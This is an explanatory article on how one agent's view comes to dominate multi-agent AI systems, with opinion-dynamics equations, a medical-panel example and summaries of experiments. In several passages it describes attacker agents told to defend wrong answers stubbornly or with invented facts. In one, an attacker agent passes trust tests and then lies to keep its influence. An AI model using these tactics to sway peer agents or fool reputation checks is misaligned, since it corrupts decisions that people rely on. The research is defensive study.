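# Single-agent capture in multi-agent AI systems: how one agent's view comes to dominate and how to detect it

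## What is single-agent capture?

Single-agent capture is a lasting pattern in which one agent's view determines a multi-agent AI system's decisions, even though the system is designed to give other agents a say and the dominant agent's competence does not justify that much influence. An agent here is a language model with a role, instructions and sometimes tools, which reads messages and acts or replies. Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when they exchange outputs, or when a procedure combines them, to produce one result.

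Organisations often build multi-agent systems piecemeal. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a company in which one agent processes new hires, a second grants access to computer systems and a third sets up payroll. Each department automated its own work, and the agents then had to coordinate.

### Who can message whom, and who decides

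The pattern of who can send messages to whom is the system's topology. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared four topologies, and Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, adopted the same four:

- In an independent system the agents work apart and never read one another. Kim and colleagues joined the separate outputs together without comparing them; Lu and colleagues returned the first attempt that succeeded.
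- In a decentralized system every agent can message every other, usually over several rounds.
- A centralized system has an orchestrator, an agent that assigns subtasks to the others and writes the final answer from their reports. The workers exchange messages with the orchestrator and not with each other.
- A hybrid system keeps the orchestrator and adds direct links between the workers.

Centralized systems are among the most widely used in practice, according to *InconLens* (2026), a paper on diagnosing inconsistent behaviour in agent systems.

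Two multi-agent systems with the same topology, meaning the same rules about which agents can message which, can distribute decision authority differently. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists the permitted message flows and the distribution of decision authority as separate items in a design.

The simplest decision rule is a vote. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes three agents that decide how a real-world event turned out, so that bets on it can be paid. Each agent answers yes or no alone, and the result is yes if at least two agents say yes. In a second version, each agent then reads the other two's anonymised reasoning and may revise its answer. This is a short form of multi-agent debate, in which agents answer, read one another's answers and revise over several rounds.

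Other systems let one agent make the final decision. An orchestrator may count its workers' votes or write a synthesis, and Kim and colleagues treat its power to override a worker as a setting the designer chooses. An appointed final decider, unlike an orchestrator, assigns no work and only reads the other agents' opinions and gives an answer. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), Ko, Shin and colleagues built their experiments around a "representative" agent of this kind, which consults five peers. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents searched for software vulnerabilities and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent ruled on which findings were valid and new. Some systems mix majority rule with a single decider. The panel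 in *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) adopts the diagnosis most specialists share and calls on a judge agent only if the discussion ends without a majority.

### Why spread a decision over several agents

One reason is error correction. Suppose three agents each answer a question with two possible answers correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is then right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, or about 90% of the time. This gain depends on the mistakes being unrelated. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) points out that agents lose this independence as soon as they discuss, because they can then influence one another's answers.

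Designers also want varied expertise, or at least varied information, and they want agents to check each other. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) illustrates this checking with a kitchen scheduling task. A single model with all the information worked out that one worker's assignments would exceed the time limit, but assigned them anyway. In the multi-agent version, each agent tested the proposed plan against limits that only it could see, and two agents rejected plans that broke their limits. This is a single case selected as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how much checking helps.

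The measured benefit of using a team of agents instead of one varies widely. Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, topology and task with matched computing budgets. On financial analysis, a centralized team scored 0.631, 81% higher than a single agent's 0.349. On a Minecraft planning task, all four multi-agent topologies did worse than a single agent, and the independent topology scored 70% lower.

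Groups of agents can also fail to pool what their members know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts held by individual agents favoured the right one. Groups running the company's Mythos 5 model chose correctly in about 85% of episodes. Groups running the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

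When a question has no correct answer, a multi-agent system should aim to represent different views. *Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a design for deliberation among agents with different values and requires that "no single agent can determine the outcome". Single-agent capture occurs when a system's design includes this requirement but one agent determines the outcome in practice.

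### A working definition

Single-agent capture is not an established technical term. As a working definition, a system in which several agents are supposed to have a say suffers from it when three conditions hold:

1. The final decision follows one agent's view when someone varies that view and leaves everything else alone.
2. This recurs across tasks.
3. The agent's competence does not account for it.

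The first condition is that the agent's view must cause the final decision. An agent whose answer always matches the decision may have caused it, or may have been right along with everyone else. The only way to tell is to change the agent's view and see whether the decision changes.

Some influence is normal. In the three-agent vote above, reversing one agent's vote changes the outcome whenever the other two disagree, which happens in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases. Capture would push one agent's figure far above this healthy level, though there is no agreed cut-off. The second condition keeps a single lucky or persuasive performance from counting as capture.

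The third is the hardest to establish, because a stronger model may win arguments by being right. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, ruled this out with a game that has no correct answer, in which agents pass each other meaningless five-letter labels. They mixed a large, a medium and a small model from the same family, with eight agents of each, and started each model with a memory full of its own label. In all seven families, the population settled most often on the strongest model's label. In a version with two models and two labels, run on four families, the larger model won 67% to 83% of trials, against 50% by chance.

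When three models of similar size from different families played, wins were split much more evenly, at 39%, 36% and 25%. So more capable models gained influence that their performance on the task did not justify. But the winner in these games was a model represented by eight or twelve agents, so applying the result to a single dominant agent is an inference.

Minegishi and colleagues call the winning model the "influencer". Other researchers have named related phenomena. Ko and colleagues use "dominant speaker effect", a term from social psychology, for the influence an argument gains from being longer. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026), on mathematical models of opinion, defines stubbornness as an agent's attachment to its own initial opinion, and *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the idea to language models. In research on training,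 "lazy agents" are those that contribute almost nothing while a partner does the work. None of these terms covers all three conditions. A stubborn agent, for instance, may keep its opinion for the whole discussion without persuading anyone.

### Three votes, one judgement

For example, a medical panel of three agents (triage, cardiology and gastroenterology) might have to decide whether a patient's chest pain comes from the heart or from acid reflux. The triage agent reads the notes first and answers "reflux". The system passes that answer and the notes to the other two agents, asks each for its own diagnosis and takes a majority vote. The gastroenterology agent replies that the symptoms fit reflux and the cardiology agent agrees, but neither has gone back to the notes.

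A doctor who opens the record sees a unanimous panel, but all three votes rest on the triage agent's judgement. If it had written "heart", the other two agents would have repeated that instead. With the figures used earlier, the panel is right 80% of the time, the same as the triage agent alone and ten percentage points less than if the agents had voted independently. In one respect the doctor is worse off than with a single agent, because the unanimous vote makes the diagnosis look more reliable than it is.

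The example is invented, but real panels show much of the same behaviour. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, ran an automated auditor over 14,400 cases from six medical multi-agent designs. In 98.42% of cases, it found agents repeating initial views at least once where they should have re-examined the evidence. The auditor tends to over-report. In a 400-case check against medical experts, covering all its failure categories, it raised 48 false alarms and missed six failures. Even so, the rate is so high that the pattern is unlikely to be rare.

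*Silence is Not Consensus* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that, on hard questions from two medical question sets, two existing panel systems reached between 61% and 89% of their answers by "silent agreement", without meaningful discussion or critique. Neither team altered one agent's diagnosis to see whether the panel followed. Their figures show that agents repeat views and fail to scrutinise them, which could make capture easy, but they don't show whose view was being repeated.

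### What capture resembles

Majority pressure can produce the same unanimous record. Suppose the cardiology and gastroenterology agents both start with "heart", and the triage agent drops "reflux" because it is outnumbered. This is conformity, which means changing an answer because others hold a different one, regardless of how good their reasons are. The outcome then depends on how many agents hold a view and hardly at all on which agents they are. Ko and colleagues saw this when they instructed some of the five peers to argue for a wrong answer. Most of the models they tested as the final decider could handle one or two such peers, but their accuracy collapsed with three.

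*Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) already uses "debate capture" to describe agents with minority values being persuaded by the majority, which is nearly the opposite of capture by one agent. The two processes can reinforce each other. Once the gastroenterology agent has repeated the triage diagnosis, the cardiology agent sees two votes for it, so one agent's opinion looks like a majority view.

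A monoculture is a system whose agents share a base model and therefore tend to share errors. If all three panel members run on the same model, each might answer "reflux" from the notes alone. Their opening answers, written before any agent has read another's, would then already agree, so no agent would have captured the others. Changing the triage agent's message to "heart" need not change the other two agents' answers. Reid and colleagues therefore list monoculture and conformity as separate failure modes, and Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns against treating agreement among similar agents as a sign of reliability.

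Sometimes one agent dominates because the designer gave it authority. A hospital could let its triage agent make the decisions and have the other agents only comment. Anthropic tried something like this in a software project, with a prompt that named one agent the CEO and told the rest to take assignments from it. If such an agent prevails, the system is working as specified, whether or not the design is wise.

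Capture is harder to identify in an orchestrator, because an orchestrator writes the final answer by design. If the designer also meant it to weigh the workers' reports, then it has captured the decision when it returns the same answer whatever the workers report.

Deference to a real expert fails only the third condition. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) lets its clinical agents vote "neutral" on diagnoses outside their field, as when the system asks an addiction specialist about a narrowed artery in the neck. If the other agents vote neutral and a vascular specialist decides the diagnosis, the decision rightly follows one agent's view.

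A job title is weak evidence of competence in a language model. Zhu and colleagues found that agents failed to produce reasoning specific to their assigned specialty in 42.73% of cases. In one case, two specialists kept the same answer about a pelvic scan, but the agent that wrote the final synthesis overruled both in favour of the agent labelled "Radiology", because of its label and without checking the image. Distinguishing justified deference from capture requires measuring how well each agent does alone.

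### Whose view wins and who does the work

In the panel, the triage agent captured the view, meaning that its opinion prevailed. It may have done little of the work, perhaps writing one line that the other two agents then justified in several paragraphs. An agent can also capture the work, by doing nearly all the reasoning while its partners add a sentence of approval. A lazy agent's partner is in this position, and its opinion may or may not prevail.

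Evidence that an agent is important may show that it has captured the work without showing that it has captured the view. Lu and colleagues removed agents from their systems and measured the loss in performance, a method called ablation. By this measure, most of the importance went to roles the system cannot run without, such as the orchestrator. When they kept every role in place and swapped only the model behind it, importance in the centralized and hybrid systems was spread much more evenly across the agents on the Minecraft planning task. An orchestrator can thus be indispensable for passing work around even if its own opinion has no effect on the decision, and a triage agent whose removal would barely reduce the panel's accuracy can still determine every diagnosis it opens. Because removing an agent tests only for capture of the work, testing for capture of the view requires keeping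 the agent in place and changing what it claims.

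## How can one agent's opening view become the group's answer?

In a discussion over several rounds, each agent revises its belief after reading the others' beliefs, and the others then read the revision. An agent's opening view can therefore reach another agent twice, once directly and again through agents that have already adopted part of it. Social scientists have long modelled this process in human groups with simple equations, and researchers now fit the same equations to language models. The equations quantify how much of the group's final belief comes from each agent's opening belief.

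### Repeated averaging

The statistician Morris DeGroot published the simplest of these models in 1974. Each agent holds a belief, such as the probability that a patient's chest pain comes from reflux. In every round, each agent replaces its belief with a weighted average of the previous round's beliefs, which may include its own. The weights represent how much the agent trusts each source. They add up to one and never change.

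If every agent can reach every other through some chain of messages, their beliefs normally converge on a single value. One exception is when two agents each adopt the other's last belief and ignore their own, so they swap views forever. Giving even a little weight to their own current beliefs prevents this.

The agents converge on a weighted average of their opening beliefs. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, call each agent's weight in that average its influence weight. In one of their examples, the first of three agents splits its trust equally between the other two, the second listens only to the first, and the third listens only to the second. The agents' influence weights are then 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, respectively.

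An agent's influence weight is the sum of its listeners' influence weights, each multiplied by the trust that listener places in the agent. Only the first agent, whose weight is 2/5, listens to the third. It places half its trust in the third agent, whose weight is therefore 1/2 × 2/5 = 1/5. The second agent receives the other half of the first agent's trust and all of the third's, so its weight is 1/5 + 1/5 = 2/5. An agent therefore gains influence when influential agents listen to it, whether or not it is right.

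### Adding stubbornness

In DeGroot's model, agents have no lasting attachment to their opening opinions, so they usually end in full agreement. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen changed this in 1990 by letting each agent's opening opinion influence its view in every round. According to *Countering Election Sway* (2025), Friedkin and Francesco Bullo have argued that the Friedkin-Johnsen model is the only opinion model to have been tested in a sustained series of experiments on people.

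Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, write the Friedkin-Johnsen rule for language models like this:

bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢ sᵢ + (1 − γᵢ) αᵢ bᵢ(t) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ bⱼ(t)

- bᵢ(t) is agent i's belief in round t, a list of probabilities with one entry per possible answer.
- sᵢ is its opening belief, formed before it has read any other agent.
- γᵢ (gamma) is its stubbornness, from 0 to 1.
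- αᵢ (alpha) is its retention, also from 0 to 1, which sets how much of its current belief it carries into the next round.
- wᵢⱼ is the share of its attention to peers that agent i gives to agent j. These shares add up to one.
- Σⱼ means that the last term adds up the contributions of all the peers agent i can read.

For example, an agent with stubbornness 0.2 and retention 0.5 forms its next belief from 20% of its opening belief, 40% of its current belief and 40% of its peers' beliefs. Both parameters make an agent slow to change, but retention only delays the movement, whereas stubbornness pulls the agent back towards its opening belief in every round. If every agent has a stubbornness of zero, the rule reduces to DeGroot's.

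If every agent is at least slightly stubborn, the beliefs settle at an equilibrium, where another round would change nothing. To find it, stack all the agents' beliefs in round t into a table B(t) and all their opening beliefs into a table S. The rule then becomes

B(t+1) = ΓS + H B(t), where H = (I − Γ)(A + (I − A)W).

Γ and A hold the agents' stubbornness and retention values on their diagonals, W holds the attention shares, and I is the identity matrix. At equilibrium B(t+1) and B(t) are the same table, B*, so

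B* = (I − H)⁻¹ Γ S.

In the matrix (I − H)⁻¹ Γ, the entry in row i and column j is the share of agent i's final belief that comes from agent j's opening belief. No entry is negative, and each row adds up to one because the rule would never move agents who all opened with the same belief. Every final belief is therefore a weighted average of the opening beliefs. The average of column j is agent j's influence weight in the group as a whole. If the system takes its answer from one appointed agent, only that agent's row counts.

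### A worked example

Take the medical panel again, but now let the agents form their own opening beliefs and then debate. The triage agent opens certain of reflux, so its belief in reflux is 1. The cardiology and gastroenterology agents open certain of a heart problem, so theirs is 0. The triage agent has a stubbornness of 0.8 and the other two have 0.1 each. All three split their attention equally between their two peers and retain nothing of their current belief. Writing T, C and G for the three equilibrium beliefs in reflux:

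T = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (C + G)/2

C = 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (T + G)/2

G = 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (T + C)/2

The cardiology and gastroenterology agents are in identical positions, so C = G. The second equation becomes C = 0.45T + 0.45C, which gives C = (0.45/0.55)T ≈ 0.818T. Putting this into the first equation gives T = 0.8 + 0.164T, so T ≈ 0.957 and C = G ≈ 0.783. The group average is (0.957 + 0.783 + 0.783)/3 ≈ 0.84.

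Only the triage agent gave reflux any probability at the start, so 0.84 is its influence weight. The other two agents share the remaining 0.16, at 0.08 each. If all three had been equally stubborn, each would have had a weight of one third, no matter how stubborn they were.

A vote on the opening answers would have produced "heart" by two to one. But the two specialists' belief in reflux rises from 0 to 0.45 in the first round of discussion and to 0.56 in the second, so all three agents end up favouring reflux. The triage agent prevails because it gives way less than the others, without needing a better argument or special authority.

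An agent's influence depends on how stubborn it is compared with its partners. In this set-up, each agent's influence weight is proportional to γ/(3 − γ), where γ is its stubbornness. An agent with a stubbornness of 0.2 holds 51% of the influence if its two partners have 0.1 each, while an agent with 0.8 holds 37% if its partners have 0.7 each. One stubborn agent among less stubborn ones is therefore a greater risk than a group of stubborn agents.

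Stubbornness can protect a group if all its members have some. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* measured how language models distort a belief when they put it into words. Two GPT models exaggerated in both directions, while a Llama model shifted every belief downwards. In groups whose members only averaged their beliefs, these distortions built up over the rounds into a confident and wrong consensus. When the same models stayed anchored to their opening beliefs, the group drifted much less.

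### Who gains influence in real discussions

Bause and colleagues fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen model to real discussions to see which agents gained influence. Five agents discussed each question for five rounds in a decentralized system. The study used 300 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers academic and professional subjects, 300 from BBQ, which tests for social bias, and 100 from CommonsenseQA.

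The agents ran on GPT-5.4 Mini or one of two sizes of Qwen2.5. In most conditions, the team gave them contrasting prompts, for example casting one as a doctor and another as a careless student. In every round, each agent stated a probability for each answer option. The team then fitted stubbornness, retention and attention values to those probabilities.

The fit was close, with a mean squared error of about 0.002, or a typical miss of four or five percentage points on an answer option. In the fitted weights, influence was concentrated in a small subset of the agents, although the evidence for this comes from example questions rather than an overall statistic. The most stubborn agents in a group tended to be the most influential, but this link is partly built in because the formula for the influence weight includes stubbornness.

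A more informative result concerns an agent's confidence, which can be calculated from its opening belief before the discussion begins. Bause and colleagues scored confidence as 1 when an agent put all its probability on one answer and 0 when it spread the probability evenly. With two possible answers, an agent that is 90% sure scores 0.53 and one that is 60% sure scores 0.03. They also calculated relative confidence by dividing each agent's score by the second-highest score in the group.

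In one study, more confident agents gained more influence, and an agent's confidence relative to the others predicted its influence better than its confidence alone. In one of its discussions, most of the agents opened with a wrong answer and the most confident agent persuaded them to adopt the right one. Confident agents were also less willing to change their answers, whether or not they started in the majority. This suggests that confidence increases influence by making agents more stubborn, though the study observed differences in confidence and did not set them experimentally.

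The team then trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict influence from confidence, competence, prompt type and agreement with the group. On discussions held back from training, the models explained about 70% of the variation in influence (R² of 0.7). They also predicted whether an agent would be the most influential in its group with an accuracy of 0.9. That accuracy is less impressive than it looks if the test set was unbalanced, because only one agent in five can be the most influential, so always answering "no" would score 0.8.

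More competent agents, meaning those that initially gave the correct answer a higher probability, also tended to gain influence, but this link was weaker than the one between stubbornness and influence. Confidence and competence were correlated in these experiments, so following the confident agent was often reasonable. But when an agent is confident and wrong, the same process spreads its mistake.

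The influence weights also changed from question to question. Bause and colleagues therefore compare a group of agents to a "mixture of experts", a design in which a router decides which specialist to rely on for each input. They derive conditions under which this beats a single agent or a fixed average. An agent with a weight of 0.84 on one question may have almost none on the next, so high influence on a single question does not by itself amount to capture.

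### One agent that never gives way

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) uses the Friedkin-Johnsen model to study deliberate attacks. In this model, if one agent never changes its belief and the others only average beliefs, with no stubbornness of their own, every agent connected to the unmoving one eventually adopts its opening belief completely. This happens however little the others trust it, because no other belief stays fixed and each round closes part of the remaining gap.

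When the other agents have little trust in the unmoving agent, they shift toward its view more slowly, which matters because real discussions are short. If two pliable agents each give its view half the weight, they move 97% of the way to it in five rounds. If they give it only 5%, they move 23% of the way. The theorem describes where a discussion would end up if it never stopped, so it overstates the danger in a debate of two or three rounds.

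When the other agents are also somewhat stubborn, the takeover is only partial, and its size depends on the topology. Abedini and colleagues compared a decentralized layout (a complete network) with a star, where the hub corresponds to an orchestrator and the outer agents to workers. Suppose there are six agents, and each honest one ends up guided half by its own opening belief and half by its peers, giving each peer equal weight. Their formulas give an agent that never changes its view 58% of the influence at the hub of a star, 31% in a complete network and 23% on the edge of a star. The outer agents hear only from the hub, so its share does not depend on how much they trust it compared with others.

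The team tested this order on six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. They used 100 questions from CommonsenseQA and 100 that required choosing the right software tool. They gave one agent, the attacker, a randomly chosen wrong answer as its own belief and told it to keep defending that answer. After ten rounds, they measured how often honest agents had switched from a correct opening answer to a wrong one, counting only questions that the whole group got right without an attacker. The rate was 65% with the attacker at the hub, 33% in the complete network and 24% with the attacker on the edge.

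These experiments come close to demonstrating capture as the working definition describes it. The attacker's answer was random and wrong, so competence cannot explain its success, and the effect appeared across 200 questions. But the attacker's prompt told it to be stubborn, so although the results show that one stubborn agent can win a group over to its answer, they don't show how often an agent becomes that stubborn without being told to. Susceptibility also varied widely between models. In one comparison without defences, averaged over the three layouts, the attack succeeded 49% of the time against Ministral-3-14B and 9% against GPT-OSS-120B.

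Abedini and colleagues propose three kinds of defence: adding more honest agents, making honest agents harder to persuade, and reducing the attention given to unreliable agents. Adding agents helped least when the attacker was at the hub. Making every agent more stubborn makes it harder for the group to agree at all. Even without an attacker, an honest agent that is stubborn and not very competent can also pull the result towards its own mistakes.

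For the third defence, the system tested agents on questions with known answers and told the others how much to trust each one. This worked well until the attacker learned to answer the test questions correctly and lie afterwards. The attack then succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-OSS-120B. Continuing to test agents at random times reduced this to 15%. A reputation that the system never updates can therefore give a dishonest agent more influence than having no reputation.

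### When averaging reaches the truth

Averaging can still be a good way to decide. Golub and Jackson proved an exact condition for a group that follows DeGroot's rule to arrive at the right answer. Each agent in their model starts with an independent estimate that is correct on average but contains some random error. As the group grows, the consensus approaches the truth if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks towards zero.

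The consensus is a weighted average of the opening estimates, so its error is the same weighted average of their errors. Independent errors tend to cancel out if none has too much weight. If one agent keeps an influence weight of 0.3, 30% of its error stays in the consensus, even among a million agents. The same problem arises if all the agents keep attending to a small, fixed group, even when no single member stands out.

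A star network fails this test. Abedini and colleagues show that, under pure averaging, if the hub and the outer agents retain their current beliefs to the same degree, the hub's opening belief has an influence weight of one half, however many outer agents there are. A complete network with equal attention passes because each agent's weight shrinks as the network grows.

Golub and Jackson's theorem is about very large groups, but the same logic gives a rough measure for the systems described here, most of which have between three and eight agents. If the agents' opening errors are independent and equally large, the variance of the group's error equals one agent's variance multiplied by the sum of the squared influence weights. For the hospital's three-agent panel, that sum is 0.84² + 0.08² + 0.08² ≈ 0.72, compared with 0.33 for equal weights. The panel is then about as accurate as 1.4 independent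 agents.

In a monoculture, even giving every agent equal influence doesn't remove the error the agents share. Quick agreement doesn't indicate a correct answer either, since Golub and Jackson found that how quickly a group reaches consensus is unrelated to its accuracy.

### How far the equations can be trusted

Language models debate by reading and writing text, without using these equations, which researchers fit afterwards to the probabilities that the agents report. A flexible model can fit past data without capturing the process behind it. The update rule implies 25 adjustable values for a discussion among five agents. On a BBQ question, which has three answer options, these values have to reproduce only 50 independent figures. Some of the change in influence weights between questions may therefore be noise from the fitting, although Bause and colleagues predicted influence better than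 would be possible if it were only noise.

Abedini and colleagues tested the model more strictly by fitting it to the first seven rounds of discussion and predicting the last three. Its predictions explained 77% to 97% of the variation, depending on the language model and the question set. This is encouraging, but beliefs usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, so predicting no further change would also have done well.

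Influence weights are also hard to estimate reliably when a group reaches full agreement, as Bause and colleagues' agents usually did. Under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, agents that start with different beliefs end in full agreement only in special cases, such as when they have almost no stubbornness. The weights then depend on ratios between very small numbers, so slight errors in the fit can change them a great deal. The team excluded 4% of the fitted discussions because the calculation became unstable in this way.

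The fit also varies between language models. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found that most of the models it tested broadly followed the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, and that DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 also matched DeGroot's simpler rule. Mistral Large had the worst fit and probably forms its opinions in some other way. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) adds that fitting the attention weights together with the other parameters mixes the agents' own traits with the effects of their network. An agent that looks influential in one topology may owe this to its position, and could lose its influence in another.

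The most serious objection comes from *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026). If final beliefs are weighted averages of opening beliefs, they can never leave the range in which the agents started. For example, if every agent opens with a belief between 20% and 40%, the group cannot finish at 70%. Yet with some model families, the belief in the correct answer moved outside the opening range. The paper's explanation is that these agents are drawn to an anchor that differs from the opening belief they stated. Where this happens, part of the final belief comes from no agent's opening view, so influence weights that add up to one overstate how much the opening views contributed.

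These equations suit multiple-choice questions because an agent's belief is then a short list of probabilities. A group that writes software or drafts a treatment plan has no such list, and neither Bause and colleagues nor Abedini and colleagues tested open-ended work. Even on multiple-choice questions, a fitted influence weight only estimates what would have happened if an agent had opened with a different view.

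## What makes other agents adopt one agent's view?

Other agents may move towards one agent's view because of the length of its message, the quality of its reasons or the label attached to the message. An influence weight doesn't distinguish between these causes, so researchers keep the question and the reading agent the same and change one feature of the message or its sender.

### One wrong peer, at greater length

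Ko and colleagues ran such tests on their "representative" agent and its five peers. Each peer writes an answer and a reason. Honest peers receive only the question, while misleading peers also receive a hidden instruction to defend one particular wrong answer as persuasively as they can, inventing facts if necessary. The representative reads the five opinions in random order, each labeled only with an agent number, and answers once.

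The team varied how many peers were misleading, how capable they were, how long their arguments were and what rhetorical style they used. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, BBQ and MetaTool, which tests how well a model decides when to use a software tool and which one to pick. Each BBQ question comes with text that either states the answer or doesn't give enough information to determine it, in which case the correct response is to say so.

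Accuracy depended heavily on the number of misleading peers. With GPT-4o in every role, accuracy on the undecidable BBQ questions about gender was 97% with no misleading peer and 96% with two, but fell to 83% with three, 38% with four and 17% with five. For most of the other models, accuracy also dropped at three misleading peers, but for Qwen2.5 7B it declined from the first. On MMLU-Pro's science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell more gradually, from 54% with none to 41% with three and 20% with five.

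Most of the models tested were GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which date from 2024. The team also tried o4-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers, as the representative, with GPT-4o as its peers. On undecidable BBQ questions about race, o4-mini scored 99% with two misleading peers, 67% with three and 28% with five. When the text stated the answer, the scores were 99%, 88% and 72%. Reasoning did not remove the effect, although newer reasoning models may resist it better.

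The experiment on argument length is closer to capture than to conformity, because only one of the five peers was misleading. The team asked that peer to write between one sentence and three paragraphs, while the honest peers each wrote one sentence. They tested two sizes of Qwen2.5, using the same model in every role. The table shows the representative's accuracy in per cent, with the MMLU-Pro rows averaged over all subjects.

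| Questions | Model | 1 sentence | 3 sentences | 5 sentences | 1 paragraph | 3 paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ gender, answer stated | 7B | 77.2 | 77.6 | 77.1 | 75.0 | 74.0 |
| BBQ gender, answer stated | 14B | 81.4 | 79.8 | 77.5 | 77.2 | 71.9 |
| BBQ race, answer stated | 7B | 85.8 | 86.4 | 85.3 | 83.9 | 82.7 |
| BBQ race, answer stated | 14B | 91.4 | 89.1 | 86.5 | 86.0 | 81.2 |
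| MMLU-Pro | 7B | 38.8 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 37.1 | 36.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 14B | 46.7 | 46.6 | 46.9 | 46.4 | 46.0 |

Without a misleading peer, the 14B model scored 83% and 94% on the two sets of BBQ questions in the table. A one-sentence wrong argument therefore lowered its score by two or three percentage points, and a three-paragraph one lowered it by 11 to 13.

Ko and colleagues suggest that a wordy argument can lower accuracy as much as additional wrong peers. This roughly holds for the 7B model, where three paragraphs from one misleading peer lowered accuracy on these BBQ questions about as much as one sentence each from two misleading peers. For the 14B model, adding a second wrong peer lowered accuracy more than lengthening one peer's argument did, to 65% on gender questions and 73% on race questions.

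Length made little difference on other questions. It lowered the 14B model's MMLU-Pro score by less than one point and the 7B model's by about two. The 14B model's accuracy hardly changed on the undecidable BBQ questions.

One of the team's examples may explain why the effect was so uneven. A text describes a woman at a crisis centre as an experienced therapist who was able to help, and the question is who counsels survivors there. Several honest peers each named the woman in one sentence. The misleading peer took five sentences to argue that the text did not contain enough information, and the representative adopted this answer and repeated some of its phrasing. A plea for caution may be unusually persuasive in a test of social bias, where jumping to conclusions is often the mistake. Longer arguments also tend to contain more reasons, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length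 from that of content.

### Capability, style and confidence

In a separate test, Ko and colleagues kept the representative on Qwen2.5 7B and changed the model behind the single misleading peer. The representative scored 88.9% on BBQ when the peer also ran on Qwen2.5 7B, and 84.4% when the peer ran on GPT-4o. On MetaTool's questions about whether a tool is needed, the same change lowered accuracy from 57.8% to 50.7%. Changing the peer's model had little effect on a representative running on Qwen2.5 14B.

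The representative was not told which model had written a message, so the difference had to come from the text. Length explains little of it, because the more capable models typically added fewer than ten words. With three misleading peers, Qwen2.5 14B sometimes misled a Qwen representative more than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o is generally more capable. The team suspects that arguments sway a model more when their style resembles its own.

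More capable agents also gain followers when there is no correct answer. *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) simulated more than 2,500 debates on five contentious topics. Initially neutral agents tended to align with the larger group or with more intelligent agents. Factual accuracy can't explain the more intelligent agents' influence on such topics, or the strongest model's success in Minegishi and colleagues' game of meaningless labels.

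Ko and colleagues also told misleading peers to stress their own expertise, argue from logic and evidence, or appeal to emotion, and compared each style with neutral arguments from the same number of peers. With three misleading peers, none of the styles lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy further, and some slightly improved it. But appeals to expertise and logic lowered Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy in every subject area of MMLU-Pro, and all three styles lowered it on undecidable BBQ questions, by up to seven points. When the text stated the answer, style had no effect. Since three peers were already pushing the wrong answer, these results show that style can strengthen a majority but don't show whether it can make one agent prevail alone.

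A single attacker can do more damage by working harder on its arguments. In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) put one agent with coherent, confident and misleading arguments into a debate. It lowered the system's accuracy by 10–40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Two common ways of improving a model's output could make the attack stronger: generating several drafts and sending the best one, and looking up documents to support an argument. The documents made the argument more credible even when the search returned poor material. Adding agents or debate rounds did not reliably protect the system.

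This effect is much larger than the one Ko and colleagues found for a single misleading peer with a one-sentence argument. In a debate, an attacker has several chances to persuade the other agents, and each agent it persuades can then repeat the attacker's view to the rest.

A designer can accidentally make an agent more persuasive by writing a strong belief into its prompt. Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, found that such beliefs made agents more persuasive and less likely to change their views. This is consistent with the link between confidence, stubbornness and influence in fitted discussions.

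### Reasons and bare answers

An agent's message contains an answer and the reasoning behind it. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each part influences other agents. The study used Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, three open models that are small by current standards, with 8 to 10 billion parameters. Three copies of one model answered each question, then read one another's responses and revised their own for three rounds.

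A third of the 2,400 questions are about knowledge and reasoning, a third about moral values, and a third about safety, which includes deciding whether to refuse a harmful request. Across all three groups, 700 questions have no reference answer, so a change of answer on them can show influence but can't be counted as a correction or a mistake.

Agents sometimes change their answers just because they reconsider a question. Batra and colleagues therefore paired every debate with a reflection control, a run in which the same agents revised for the same number of rounds without seeing one another. Only the difference between debate and reflection can be due to the other agents.

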